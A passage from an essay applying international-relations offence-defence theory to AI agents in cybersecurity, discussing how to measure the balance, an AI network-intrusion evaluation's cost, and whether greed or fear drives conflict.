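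All of this reasoning assumes that attack can be easier or harder than defence, an idea some scholars think is too vague to use. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), the political scientist Jack Levy objected that writers had given the offence-defence balance too many meanings. The problem is at least as bad in cyber conflict, where Lohn finds that people use the term for the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce and even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. He and colleagues once compiled estimates of the cost of offensive operations, which varied by six orders of magnitude. GAO reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI.

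Sean Lynn-Jones defended the theory in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995), arguing that it concerns the relative cost of attacking and defending, so it can work even if nobody can label each weapon offensive or defensive. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the ratio between what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory and what the defender spends on its own forces. They proposed measuring it for particular pairs of states.

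The published evidence on AI covers only the attacker's half of the ratio in this definition. GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168 to break into the test network, but nobody has published what a defender would have to spend to protect it. The institute could find out by adding an agent that defends the network, raising the defender's budget until half of the attacks fail, and comparing the two sides' spending. The result would apply only to networks like that one, but Glaser and Kaufmann think the balance can be measured for specific cases of this kind.

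### Greed or fear

A different criticism is that greed causes most conflict, so reassurance addresses the wrong problem. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller argued that if every state wanted only security, none would have much to fear, so the danger comes from states that want more than they have. Cybercrime fits this description well. Lohn notes that criminals, usually seeking money, have carried out many of the most disruptive attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals.

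In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser replies that the dilemma still matters when some states are greedy. States that seek only security cannot be sure which others are greedy, so they may still fear and provoke one another. The offence-defence balance also affects greedy states, which are easier to deter when conquest is difficult.

Both points carry over to agents, but they apply to different parties. The freight company cannot reassure a ransomware gang and has no reason to try, since only better defences will make the gang's work less profitable. It does have reason to reassure its competitor, because each company may want only to protect its own bookings but suspect the other of planning to steal them.
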